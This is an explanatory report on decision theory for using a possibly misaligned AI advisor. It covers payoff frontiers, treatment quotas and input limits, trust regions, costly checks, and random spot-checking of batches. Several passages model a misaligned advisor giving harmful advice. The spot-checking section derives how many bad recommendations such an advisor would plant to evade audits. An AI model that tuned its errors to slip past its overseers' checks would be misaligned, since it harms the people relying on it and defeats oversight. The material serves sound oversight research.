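# Cheap verification of an AI advisor and the trade-off between best-case and worst-case payoffs

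## Best-case and worst-case payoffs from following an advisor

Economists and computer scientists both study how far a decision-maker should rely on an advisor that knows more than she does and may be working against her. Investors faced this problem with their brokers long before artificial intelligence existed. AI systems make it harder because they can find patterns that their users cannot confirm, and because users often cannot tell what objective a system in effect pursues. An advisor is *aligned* if its recommendations serve the decision-maker and *misaligned* if they serve some other end. The decision-maker must decide how to use the advice before she knows which kind of advisor she has.

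Suppose a factory manager asks an AI system how to set a machine. She can always leave the machine alone, which gives her a *default payoff* of 0. Following a good recommendation raises her payoff by *g*, and following a bad one lowers it by *h*. Let *g* be 10 and *h* be 40, since wrecking a machine usually costs more than tuning it earns.

Each policy then has two payoffs. The *best-case payoff*, or aligned-case payoff, is what the policy yields when the advisor is aligned. The *worst-case payoff* is what it yields when the advisor tries to do as much harm as it can. If we write the worst case first, ignoring the advisor gives (0, 0) and following it gives (−h, g), here (−40, 10). She can also follow it with probability t, which gives (−th, tg), so deciding by coin toss gives (−20, 5). All these pairs lie on the line segment from (0, 0) to (−h, g).

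The *frontier* is the set of pairs of best-case and worst-case payoffs that no available policy improves on in both respects. If the manager can only follow the advisor, ignore it or mix the two, her frontier is that line. It is a *hard trade-off*, meaning that any sizeable gain in the worst-case payoff lowers the best-case payoff by a comparable amount; for example, halving the possible loss also halves the possible gain.

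One way to choose a point on the line is to give the worst case a weight η between 0 and 1, give the best case the remaining weight 1 − η, and pick the policy with the highest weighted sum. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed this criterion in 1951, in a discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, a research group in mathematical economics. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that the weights could also vary with the size of the gap between the two cases, and that Hurwicz went on to characterise the wider family of rules that depend only on the best and worst outcomes. Kenneth Arrow seems to have helped tidy that result for publication. The joint version, *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 2011, the date of the online edition), poses the problem as a choice among actions whose consequences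 depend on an unknown state of nature.

For the factory manager, the sum is −40η + 10(1 − η), which is positive only if η is below 1/5. In general, following beats ignoring when η is below g/(g + h). Because the frontier is straight, the manager chooses one end or the other unless η equals this threshold, in which case she is indifferent among all the points.

### A treatment decision

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) develops this idea with a medical example. A designer, such as a hospital, must decide which patients receive a risky treatment. The payoff is +1 for treating a patient whom the treatment helps, −1 for treating a patient whom it does not help, and 0 for withholding treatment. The designer knows from past data what share of a group the treatment helps, but not which members. The AI has access to further attributes of each patient, such as genetic markers, images or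 clinical notes, and has information the designer lacks about how these relate to success.

The designer can limit the AI in two ways. The first is to fix the treatment rate, which is the share of the group that will receive treatment, and let the AI pick the patients. The second is to restrict the AI's inputs, which is modeled as a lower and an upper bound on the success rate among patients who look the same to the AI. If the lower bound is 1/3, for instance, no set of patients that the AI can single out has a success rate below 1/3. The designer commits to the rate and the bounds first. The AI, which knows the true relation between attributes and outcomes, then chooses whom to treat.

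In this model's best case, the AI is aligned and the attributes are as useful for finding the right patients as the bounds allow. In the worst case, the AI is misaligned and the attributes are as useful as possible for finding the wrong patients.

Fudenberg and Liang's simplest example has one group of patients with a treatment success rate of 4/9. Suppose there are 900 patients, of whom the treatment would help 400 and fail 500. A designer who doesn't use the AI treats nobody, since treating everybody would produce 100 more failures than successes. The resulting pair of payoffs, (0, 0), is the *distrust point*. A designer who relies on the AI sets the quota at 400 and lets it see everything. An aligned AI then treats exactly the 400 patients who benefit, for a payoff of 400/900, or 4/9 per patient. A misaligned AI treats 400 of the 500 patients whom the treatment fails, for a payoff of −4/9.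 The pair (−4/9, 4/9) is the *reliance point*.

Each place in the quota, up to the 400th, adds 1 to the payoff if an aligned AI fills it and subtracts 1 if a misaligned AI does. A quota of 100 therefore gives +100 or −100, and a quota of 200 gives +200 or −200. Plotted against each other, the best-case and worst-case payoffs form a line of slope −1. Larger quotas are worse. The 401st patient is a failure even in the best case, and the worst-case payoff keeps falling until the quota reaches 500, when a misaligned AI has no more patients to harm. Treating all 900 gives an average of −1/9 per patient whatever the AI does.

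The same slope appears in groups where the default is to treat everyone. If treatment helps seven patients in ten, treating all of them yields 0.4 per patient. Setting the quota at 70 percent yields 0.7 if the AI is aligned and 0.1 if it is misaligned, so the designer could gain or lose 0.3. Fudenberg and Liang prove that this holds for any mixture of groups as long as the inputs are unrestricted, because any freedom that helps an aligned AI find the right patients helps a misaligned one avoid them equally well. The designer should therefore rely on the AI fully if the worst case gets less than half the weight, and not use it at all if the worst case gets more than half.

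Without the quota, a misaligned AI could recommend treatment for all 500 patients whom treatment fails, and the worst case would drop from −4/9 to −5/9 with no change in the best case. The quota lowers h from 5/9 to 4/9, which equals g, but it cannot make the exchange better than one for one.

Restricting the inputs can limit the loss from following a misaligned AI. Suppose success rates have a lower bound b and no upper bound. If the overall success rate is p, the designer treats a share r = (p − b)/(1 − b) of patients. This is the largest share that could consist wholly of successes while the untreated patients would still have a success rate of at least b. In the best case every treated patient benefits, so the payoff is r. In the worst case only a fraction b of them do, so the payoff is r(2b − 1). With p = 4/9 and b = 1/3, r is 1/6, or 150 of the 900 patients. An aligned AI scores +150.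 A misaligned AI can do no worse than 50 successes and 100 failures, which scores −50. Per patient, the (worst-case, best-case) pair is (−1/18, 1/6).

| Lowest success rate in any set the AI can single out | Patients treated, of 900 | Best case | Worst case | Loss risked per unit of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no restriction) | 400 | +400 | −400 | 1 |
| 1/5 | 275 | +275 | −165 | 0.6 |
| 1/3 | 150 | +150 | −50 | 0.33 |
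| 2/5 | about 67 | +67 | −13 | 0.2 |

For a designer who puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, full reliance with unrestricted inputs gives a weighted sum of −1/9, so the designer would rather do without the AI. The bound of 1/3 raises the sum to +1/36, and Fudenberg and Liang show that no other choice of bounds and rate does better at that weight. But compared with full reliance, the designer gives up five eighths of the possible gain to remove seven eighths of the possible loss.

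In a group where treatment usually fails, the designer lets the AI see any information that could identify a sure success but withholds information that could identify a sure failure, because a misaligned AI would use the latter. In a group where treatment usually succeeds, the designer does the opposite. However, the lower bound can never exceed the group's success rate, so it protects best when that rate is close to one half. If three age groups have success rates of 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10, a designer who grows more cautious stops using the AI in the 1/10 group first and in the 4/9 group last.

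In the first version of *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), the AI reports a statistical relationship between attributes and need for treatment, and the designer uses the report to decide whom to treat, with no quota. The 2026 version proves that the designer never does worse by fixing the treatment rate and letting the AI choose whom to treat.

The paper uses quotas and input limits because they are controls "that do not require case-by-case verification". An institution can often count how many people it treated or hired without being able to judge whether each decision was right. The paper's frontier therefore applies to a decision-maker who cannot examine any recommendation on its merits. Many recommendations can be examined with some effort, and this makes other payoff pairs possible.

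### When the probability of alignment is known

Fudenberg and Liang's designer has no estimate of how likely the AI is to be aligned, and the weight η expresses only caution. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) instead assumes a known probability α that the adviser is aligned, in which case it truthfully reports its belief about the state of the world. With probability 1 − α it is misaligned and can send any message. The decision-maker chooses the rule that maximises α times her payoff if the adviser is aligned plus 1 − α times the lowest payoff that any message strategy could inflict if it is misaligned. This is Hurwicz's weighted sum, with the probability of alignment as the weight on the good case. Unlike Fudenberg and Liang's designer, she also knows how well informed the adviser is, so the model leaves unspecified only how a misaligned adviser behaves.

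When the decision-maker chooses between two actions and has no information of her own, she should either follow the advisor completely or ignore it. Following is better if αg exceeds (1 − α)h, that is, if α is above h/(g + h). The factory manager should follow her advisor if it is more than 80 percent likely to be aligned and otherwise ignore it. In the treatment example without a quota, g is 4/9 and h is 5/9, so the threshold is 5/9. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the threshold in such two-action problems is never below one half. This is because the default is already the better of the two fixed actions, so thoroughly bad advice lowers the payoff by at least as much as perfect advice raises it.

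Richer decisions allow partial trust. The optimal rule then has what Dworczak and Smolin call a *trust region*, a set of reported beliefs that the decision-maker accepts as reported. If a report falls outside the region, she replaces it with the closest belief inside, where closeness depends on how much payoff she would lose from the substitution if the report were true. She then combines the result with her own information in the usual way.

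In the worked example, a doctor must decide whether to order more tests, using her own impression of the patient and an AI system's reported probability of illness, which is based on a scan. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and before they look at the patient, all degrees of belief are equally likely for both of them. If the AI is 75 percent likely to be aligned, the formula puts the trust region between 0.36 and 0.64. At 90 percent it runs from 0.24 to 0.76, and at 99 percent from 0.08 to 0.92. Even when the system is almost certainly aligned, then, the doctor should treat a report of 99 percent as if it were 92 percent. An aligned system seldom holds such extreme beliefs, whereas a misaligned one would benefit from reporting them if the doctor took them literally.

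Without any AI, the doctor orders tests when her own estimate of the probability of illness exceeds 0.5. If the system is 75 percent likely to be aligned, clipping means that even its most alarming report lowers this cut-off only to 0.36, so the report alone can never determine her decision. She does not need to commit to the clipping rule in advance because, under mild technical conditions, it is already her best response to the most harmful adviser she could face.

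When the alignment probability α is one half or less, the trust region in this example shrinks to the prior belief and the doctor ignores the AI, because a misaligned adviser can jam the message by lying often enough to make it uninformative. Suppose a state is equally likely to be "sick" or "healthy" and the adviser observes it exactly. If α is 0.4, a misaligned adviser can lie five times in six. The message is then right with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6, which is one half, so it carries no information. If α is 0.6, a misaligned adviser cannot do this, because even if it always lies, the message is right 60 percent of the time.

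Jamming gets harder with more states, because a lying adviser has to name a particular wrong answer. With ten equally likely states and α = 0.2, the report is right at least one time in five, while a blind guess would be right one time in ten, so the report still carries information. For N states, Dworczak and Smolin show that the threshold lies between 1/N and 1/2, depending on what the adviser observes, and that it can take any value in that range. Thresholds below one half apply only to decisions in which every bit of extra information is useful. If the only choice is to accept or reject, the threshold stays at one half or above however many states there are.

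### A guarantee, not a forecast

If the manager follows her advisor, her worst possible payoff is −40, whatever kind of advisor it is. This does not mean that an AI system is likely to try to inflict that loss. Dworczak and Smolin say explicitly that their criterion reflects an inability to rule out any output of a misaligned system, not a belief that the system is actively adversarial. Fudenberg and Liang likewise write that a misaligned AI need not be malicious, conscious or deceptive; its effective objective need only differ from the designer's. Most such differences would produce payoffs well between the two extremes. For example, an advisor that gives the manager bad advice one time in ten and good advice otherwise is worth an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 per recommendation, so she would do well to keep it.

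*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies the expected value of delegating, which lies between the best-case and worst-case payoffs. People routinely delegate to agents whose values differ from theirs, such as a financial advisor who charges fees the client would rather not pay. In the paper's account, whether this is rational depends on the principal's beliefs about the agent's values, its accuracy and its reach, meaning the range of acts open to it. It is rational to be willing to delegate every kind of decision only if the agent is almost perfectly aligned. For a particular kind of decision, a misaligned agent can still be the better choice if the benefit of its accuracy or reach outweighs the misalignment.

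Herrmann and colleagues' approach requires the decision-maker to assign probabilities to what the agent values and what problems it will meet, which is hard to do for a new AI system. A worst-case guarantee needs no such probabilities, but it does depend on h. If the manager thinks that a bad setting loses her 40 when it can in fact burn down the plant, her guarantee is worthless. Fudenberg and Liang also acknowledge that their worst case assumes the facts and the AI's behavior are both as bad as possible for the designer. They leave the case where only one of them is for later work.

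### Consistency and robustness

Computer scientists arrived at the same pair of guarantees by studying programs that must act before their whole input is available. For example, a computer must choose which page to discard from its fast memory before later page requests arrive. Machine learning can predict those requests, but the predictions are sometimes badly wrong. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii (2020), in *Algorithms with Predictions*, an early survey of the field, say that an algorithm that uses predictions should be *consistent*, meaning that it performs close to the optimum when the prediction is right. It should also be *robust*, meaning that even with a very bad prediction it performs not much worse than an algorithm that uses none.

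Current definitions quantify the best-case and worst-case payoffs. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines an algorithm as c-consistent if its cost is at most c times the lowest possible cost whenever the prediction is exact, and r-robust if its cost is at most r times the lowest possible cost for every prediction. Consistency corresponds to the best-case payoff and robustness to the worst-case payoff, but both are ratios of costs, so smaller is better. Consistency is also stricter than Fudenberg and Liang's best case, because it assumes a correct prediction but must hold for every input.

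The standard illustration is a skier who does not know how long the season will last. Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs 100. Without a prediction, a sound rule is to rent until the rent adds up to the purchase price and then buy, which never costs more than twice the optimum. If the skier has a prediction of the season's length, she picks a number λ between 0 and 1, with smaller values for greater trust in the prediction. She buys on day 100λ if the forecast is a long season, and waits until day 100/λ if it is a short one.

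With λ = 1/2 those days are 50 and 200. If the forecast is a long season and it is right, she pays about 50 in rent and 100 for the skis. The optimum is 100, so her ratio is 1.5. If the season instead ends on the day she buys, she has spent about 150 when 50 would have been enough, a ratio of 3. The ratio is also 3 if the forecast is a short season and the season turns out to be long, because she rents for 200 days and then buys, paying about 300 when 100 would have been enough. In general the rule is (1 + λ)-consistent and (1 + 1/λ)-robust. At λ = 1/10 the two figures are 1.1 and 11. Zhao and colleagues report that no deterministic rule does better on both counts once the purchase price is large, so this curve is a frontier in the same sense as the manager's line.

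Mixing at random does not solve this problem. Zhao and colleagues consider an algorithm that draws once at the start, follows the prediction with some probability and otherwise runs a safe method. If following a bad prediction can cost an unlimited multiple of the optimum, then so can every such mixture. The manager's coin toss likewise scales down the loss h without capping it.

Researchers have worked out trade-offs of this kind for many problems. *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding* (2026) cites a range of deterministic cases, often with an exact frontier, but results for randomised algorithms have been limited to a handful of problems, including ski rental. A proof in *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (2026), which concerns buying energy over time, shows why the trade-off arises. It compares two situations in which the algorithm receives the same advice, which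 is to buy equal amounts in each of the first n rounds and nothing afterwards. In the first situation the advice is optimal, so a consistent algorithm has to buy a substantial amount in those rounds. In the second the advice is wrong, but the algorithm has already made the same purchases. Coming closer to the optimum in the first situation therefore weakens the algorithm's protection in the second.

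Some problems avoid the trade-off between best-case and worst-case payoffs. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii begin their survey with one example, the search for an item in a sorted list of n entries. The textbook method repeatedly halves the list and takes about log n steps. With a prediction of the item's position, the search can start there and widen outwards, which takes at most about 2 log η steps, where η here is the distance between the predicted and true positions. A good prediction eliminates nearly all the steps, and the worst possible one only about doubles the usual number. A single check of the predicted position shows whether the item is there and, if not, on which side to continue.

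## What one check buys

Suppose the factory manager can check a recommended setting before she uses it, for instance by simulating it. A *check* costs c and shows whether one recommendation is right. For now, we assume the result is always correct. If the recommendation passes, she follows it, and if it fails, she leaves the machine alone and gets the default payoff of 0. The derivation of her new frontier below is original, although several published models of costly verification lead to the same formulas.

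If she always checks, an aligned advisor's recommendation passes and she gets g − c. The worst a misaligned advisor can do is recommend a bad setting, which fails the check and leaves her with the default payoff minus the cost of checking. Always checking therefore gives the worst-case and best-case payoffs V = (−c, g − c).

She can also check the advice with probability q and otherwise follow it unchecked. With an aligned advisor she always gets g and loses c when she checks, so her best case is g − qc. With a misaligned advisor she loses c when she checks and h when she does not, so her worst case is −(1 − q)h − qc. As q rises from 0 to 1, the pair (worst case, best case) moves in a straight line from full reliance, (−h, g), to V.

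To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a bad setting costs 10 instead of 40, so that g = h = 10. Without checks, the manager's trade-off is then one for one, as it was for Fudenberg and Liang's designer with unrestricted inputs. If a check costs 1, V is (−1, 9).

| Probability of checking | Worst case | Best case | Best case without checks, for the same worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
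| 0.1 | −9.1 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | −5.5 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 9 | 1 |

Moving from full reliance to V lowers the best case by c and raises the worst case by h − c. Each unit of best-case payoff that the manager gives up by checking therefore raises the worst case by (h − c)/c units, which is 9 in this example. If she instead relies on the advisor less often, each unit she gives up raises the worst case by only h/g, which is 1. Relying less often discards good advice along with bad, whereas checking lets her keep the good advice and lose only c.

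To get a better worst case than V gives, she has to ignore the advisor some of the time. If she checks with probability q and otherwise ignores the advice, her payoffs are (−qc, q(g − c)). As she lowers q, she gives up 9 units of best-case payoff for each unit of worst-case payoff she gains. The frontier therefore consists of two straight segments that meet at V.

With Hurwicz's weight η on the worst case, following the advice is worth (1 − η)g − ηh, checking it is worth (1 − η)g − c, and ignoring it is worth 0. Checking beats following if ηh is more than c, and it beats ignoring if (1 − η)g is more than c. In the example, the manager should check whenever η is between 0.1 and 0.9. If she couldn't check, she would follow the advice when η is below 0.5 and ignore it when η is above 0.5.

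Within that range she should check every time, because the weighted sum changes at a constant rate as q rises. Checking only some of the time makes sense if she has a fixed limit on her expected loss. If she can accept a worst case of −5.5, for example, she needs to check only half the time.

### When a check costs too much

Checking improves on the hard trade-off only if (h − c)/c is greater than h/g. This rearranges to

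c < c* = gh/(g + h).

With g = h = 10, c* is 5. If a check costs 6, V is (−6, 4). The manager can get (−6, 6) by following the advisor with probability 0.6 and ignoring it otherwise, which has the same worst case and a better best case. So when a check costs more than c*, checking is no longer on the frontier, which is again the straight line between trust and distrust.

The threshold c* is lower than both g and h. If the possible loss is 40, as in the original example, c* rises from 5 to 8. If the loss is 1,000, c* is about 9.9. It never reaches 10, because the manager can always avoid the loss without paying for a check by ignoring the advisor. When a recommendation is very dangerous, a check is valuable because it lets her keep using the good advice.

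### Published models with the same three choices

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, derives the same threshold for readers of research papers. In the present notation, a reader gains g from using a correct result and loses h from using an incorrect one. If a paper is correct with probability ρ, which Kuhle calls the author's reputation, then ignoring it yields 0, trusting it yields ρg − (1 − ρ)h, and verifying it yields ρg − c. Readers should ignore papers with ρ below c/g, trust those with ρ above 1 − c/h, and verify the ones in between. The middle range disappears when c reaches gh/(g + h). The formulas match the manager's because ρ takes the place of 1 − η, the manager's weight on the best case.

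In Kuhle's model, papers compete for readers' limited attention, so checking one means leaving others unread. As AI makes papers easier to write, their number grows, and readers give up more by checking each one. In the limit where writing takes no effort, this loss rises to the threshold, the share of papers that readers verify falls to zero, and they believe or ignore each paper based only on its author's reputation. A large increase in recommendations can therefore bring back the hard trade-off even if each check takes no longer than before.

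Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to withhold a treatment, test first or treat at once. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015) explain in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* that a doctor should test only if the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, trace these thresholds to work by Pauker and Kassirer published in 1980. In their formulas, a test is most useful when the probability of disease would otherwise leave the doctor indifferent between treating and withholding. At that point a perfect test is worth gh/(g + h), where g is the benefit of treating a sick patient and h is the harm of treating a healthy one. An imperfect test is worth that amount times (sensitivity + specificity − 1). For example, if a test detects 90 percent of sick patients and clears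 80 percent of healthy ones, the multiplier is 0.7, so the test is worth 3.5 when a perfect test would be worth 5.

Checks also let a decision-maker benefit from an advisor that is probably misaligned. Without checks, under Dworczak and Smolin's threshold, a manager who could gain 10 or lose 40 should follow her advisor only if its probability α of being aligned is above 80 percent. If checking a recommendation reduces her payoff by 1, she should check whenever α is between 10 and 97.5 percent. An advisor that is 20 percent likely to be aligned is then worth at least 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 per recommendation.

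*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice depends on the stakes. Its example is an AI agent about to send a parcel to an address it stored sixty days ago. If the parcel contains routine documents, re-checking the address costs more than a mistake would. If it contains something valuable, the agent should confirm the address first. Let p be the probability that the address is wrong. In this report's notation, if c is below (1 − p)g, a perfect check is worthwhile whenever the loss h exceeds c/p, however large h becomes. If the check is fallible, then above some level of stakes even a confirmation would not justify sending the parcel, so the agent should decline without checking.

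Wang and colleagues also prove that a check has no value unless its result could change the decision. If the manager will follow the advisor's recommendation whatever the check shows, checking wastes c and leaves her expected loss from bad settings unchanged. An agent that scored checks by how far they reduced the average loss from a fixed action would therefore never check. Wang and colleagues built a program that instead scores each check by its effect on the decision. On a benchmark of simulated tasks, it spent 34 percent less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither policy let through a harmful action by the study's measure.

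In another group of economic models, the person being checked wants something from the decision-maker but has no wish to harm her. *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (Chen, Hu and Yang, 2022) builds on a 2014 model by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman. A principal decides whether to give an object to an agent who always wants it and who privately knows what the principal would gain. Suppose that this value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, that keeping the object is worth 0.4 to the principal, and that a check costs 0.08. Giving the object away unchecked yields an average net gain of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The average net gain rises to about 0.135 if the principal gives the object away only when the agent reports a value of at least 0.48 and a check confirms it. An agent caught lying gets nothing and so has no reason to lie, which means that every check confirms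 the agent's report.

The check in this model reveals only what the agent knows. Chen and colleagues show that if the agent knows no more than the average value, the principal gets the same payoff as without checks. The manager's check is more powerful because it tests the recommended setting itself, so it works even if the advisor doesn't know the facts.

### How thoroughly to check

The manager either checks a recommendation completely or not at all, but real reviewers can choose how long to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who searches an AI-written draft for an error. The longer the search, the smaller the chance of having missed it. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is worth the time only if more than about 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. Above that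 rate, the reviewer should spend longer on less reliable drafts, stopping when the chance of an undetected error falls to 0.85 percent. A more accurate AI system saves the reviewer time, but the finished work gets no more accurate until the system's error rate falls below 0.85 percent.

Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer that checked briefs against company filings. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose. However, it tended to check everything or nothing, switching close to the break-even rate implied by the costs in its instructions. This is closer to the manager's all-or-nothing rule than to the gradual increase Lijo's model predicts. When the instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with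 none when they gave the true rate. The experiment used a single AI model with explicit costs, so it provides no evidence of how people check.

### Checks that reveal the right action

So far, a failed check has shown the manager only that the recommended setting is wrong. As these checks get cheaper, V approaches the corner (0, g), where the worst case is the default payoff. V can't go beyond that corner, because a misaligned advisor can always withhold the good setting.

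Some checks also reveal the right action. Suppose the manager can try every setting on a spare machine, at a cost of 1, and see which is best. She then gets 9 whether the advisor is aligned or misaligned, and as the cost falls, her payoffs approach the corner (g, g). She would get the same 9 without an advisor, so the advisor can help only by letting her skip the trial. If she follows it unchecked, she gets 10 in the best case and −10 in the worst, which is 1 more or 19 less than the trial gives her. Following it unchecked is worthwhile only if the weight on the worst case is below c/(g + h), or 1/20.

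More often, the manager can find the right answer herself, but this costs more than checking a proposed one. Suppose finding a good setting without help costs C = 6 and a check costs c = 1. On her own she gets 10 − 6 = 4. With an advisor, she can check the recommendation and search herself only if it fails. Her payoff is then 10 − 1 = 9 if the advisor is aligned and 10 − 1 − 6 = 3 if it is misaligned, so she can gain up to 5 and risks only 1. If a check costs 5, she can gain only 1 and risks 5. In general, the advisor can save her C − c or waste c, and using it this way is worthwhile if c/C is less than 1 − η, the weight on the best case.

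*The Checking Problem* (2026), an analysis of AI in regulated firms, makes the same distinction. A tool is worthwhile even if people review everything, provided that checking an output takes much less effort than producing it, as in copying fields out of documents. It is not worthwhile when checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding, as in work that depends on judgement.

AI readings of chest X-rays seem to take a long time to check. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system unchecked, or check the system's output and redo the task after finding an error. Only as an illustration, they apply the model to data on one clinician who read 38 cases with and without AI. They infer that checking the AI took about 62 percent as long as reading the case unaided and caught only about 9 percent of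 its errors. The AI alone was fully correct in 37 percent of cases. If the clinician had caught every error in the same checking time and redone those cases, the work would have taken about 25 percent longer than doing it all by hand. The clinician actually finished about a third faster with the AI, but got 39 percent of cases fully right, compared with 45 percent alone. Thirty-eight cases are too few to establish such a difference.

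Advice may also change how much people investigate. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a decision-maker who sees an AI system's advice and then chooses how much more information to gather. Because the advice affects both her beliefs and her later research, it can make her final decisions better or worse.

### One check protects one decision

For a single decision with no further consequences, the manager's worst case improves only in proportion to how often she checks. If she checks a tenth of the time, it improves from −10 to −9.1, because nine times in ten the bad setting still goes into the machine and she loses the full 10. A misaligned advisor also has no reason to avoid giving bad advice, since getting caught has no consequences for it. She has to check every time to remove 90 percent of the possible loss.

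She can do better if finding an error changes how she treats the recommendations she didn't check. She might reject the whole batch that contained the error, or stop using the advisor. It would also help if a check reduced her payoff by much less. If the reduction were 0.01, she could check every recommendation and still have a best case of 9.99 and a worst case of −0.01.

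## Checking a random sample from a batch

Suppose the factory manager receives 1,000 recommended settings at once, one for each of 1,000 machines, and can finish checking before she uses any of them. She checks k of them, chosen at random. If all k pass, she follows the whole batch. If one or more fail, she rejects the whole batch and leaves all the machines alone. Checking only a random sample of the recommendations is known as *spot-checking*.

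As before, a good setting gains 10, a bad one loses 10 and each check subtracts 1. If she follows all 1,000 settings unchecked, she gets 10,000 from an aligned advisor and −10,000 from one that makes every setting bad. If she spot-checks ten settings and rejects the whole batch when any fail, the worst case rises to about −10, while the best case falls only to 9,990, provided that an aligned advisor makes no honest mistakes. Nearly all the protection comes from rejecting the batch, because if she replaced only the settings that failed and used the rest, 990 bad settings would remain and the worst case would be −9,910.

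### The chance of missing every error

If m of the N settings are bad, the first check misses them with probability (N − m)/N, the second with probability (N − m − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The chance that all k checks miss is the product of these terms, which is slightly less than

(1 − m/N)^k.

If 100 of 1,000 settings are bad, a random sample of ten contains none of them about 35 percent of the time. If 500 are bad, this happens less than 0.1 percent of the time.

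The chance that a random sample catches at least one bad setting depends on the share of bad settings and the number of checks, but hardly at all on the size of the batch. Ten checks detect a given error rate about as well in a batch of a million as in a batch of a thousand. A rule such as "check 1 percent of everything" therefore checks too few items in small batches and more than necessary in large ones. Aslam, Popa and Rivest's *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes* similarly criticizes election audits that count a fixed share of precincts, because they waste money in landslides and give poor confidence in close races.

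They also give a formula for the sample size. To catch at least one of m errors in a batch of N with probability 1 − α, an auditor needs about (N − (m − 1)/2)(1 − α^(1/m)) checks. For a 95 percent chance in a batch of 1,000, that means 29 checks if 100 settings are bad, 258 if ten are bad and 950 if only one is. Spot-checks catch widespread errors but often miss rare ones, so a misaligned advisor has to decide how many errors to risk.

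### How many errors a misaligned advisor should make

An advisor that chooses its errors based on the checking policy is an *adaptive adversary*. Suppose it knows that the manager will check k settings but doesn't know which ones. Including more bad settings does more harm if the batch passes, but makes the batch less likely to pass.

Let y be the share of good settings. A batch that passes costs the manager N[h − (g + h)y], which is a loss only if y is below h/(g + h), or one half in the example. The batch passes with probability y^k. Leaving aside the cost of the checks, her expected loss is therefore

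N y^k [h − (g + h)y].

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the advisor does the most harm when y = [k/(k + 1)] × [h/(g + h)]. The expected loss is then

N(g + h) × [h/(g + h)]^(k+1) × k^k/(k + 1)^(k+1).

With ten checks, the advisor should make about 545 of the 1,000 settings bad. If the batch passed, the manager would lose 909, but it passes only about four times in ten thousand. Her expected loss is 0.34, plus 10 for the checks.

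| Checks | Best case | Most harmful number of bad settings | Chance that the batch passes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100% | −10,000 |
| 1 | 9,999 | 750 | 25% | −1,251 |
| 2 | 9,998 | 667 | 11% | −372 |
| 5 | 9,995 | 583 | 1.3% | −26 |
| 8 | 9,992 | 556 | 0.15% | −9.7 |
| 10 | 9,990 | 545 | 0.04% | −10.3 |

Each additional check cuts the expected loss by at least half, so after eight checks, a ninth would cost more than it saves. These figures include the cost of all k checks, but the manager would pay less if she stopped at the first failure.

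The advisor could make the batch more likely to pass by including fewer bad settings. A batch with 67 bad settings would pass half the time, but the manager would still gain 8,660 from using it, because the 933 good settings far outweigh the bad ones. To hurt her, the advisor has to make more than half the settings bad, and ten checks would almost always find at least one of them.

Because the expected loss shrinks so fast with each check, larger batches need few extra checks. For a million settings, 17 checks keep the worst case to about −19. More checks are needed when each bad setting loses more, because a smaller share of bad settings is then enough to make the batch harmful. If a bad setting loses 40, as in the original example, each check removes only a little over a fifth of the expected loss. For a batch of 1,000, the manager then gets her best worst case, about −27, with 23 checks,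 compared with −40,000 if she checks nothing.

### When good recommendations do not make up for bad ones

These results rely on the good settings in a batch offsetting the bad ones. A safety inspector might refuse to count them that way, for instance because bad settings injure workers and good ones only raise output. If only the harm counts, the expected loss from m bad settings is

mh(1 − m/N)^k.

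The expected loss is greatest when m is N/(k + 1), where it is about Nh/(ek), with e about 2.718. With ten checks, the advisor does the most damage by making 91 settings bad. These escape all ten checks 39 percent of the time and cause an expected loss of 350, about a thousand times the loss when the good settings counted.

Doubling the number of checks now only halves the expected loss. The manager's total cost, kc + Nh/(ek), is lowest when k is the square root of Nh/(ec), which is about 61 in the example. The advisor then does the most damage by making 16 settings bad, and the batch passes about 37 percent of the time. The manager pays 61 for checks and loses 60 on average to bad settings, so her worst case is about −121. Her best case is 9,939. If she checked every setting, her worst case would be −1,000 and her best case 9,000.

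The total cost grows with the square root of the batch size. For a million settings it is about 3,800, so the cost per setting falls from 0.12 to less than 0.004. Larger batches still help the manager, as long as she can wait for them.

### Spot-checking outsourced work

When the manager had a single decision to make, an advisor was no use if checking its answer took her as much work as finding one herself. With a batch of decisions, the advisor can still save her most of the work, because she can check only a random sample. In *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation*, Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2013) study projects such as SETI@home, which send pieces of a large computation to many volunteers' computers. They note that for many tasks, verifying an output takes as much work as computing it again. But a project that sends out 1,000 tasks and recomputes ten of them does only 1 percent of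 the work itself.

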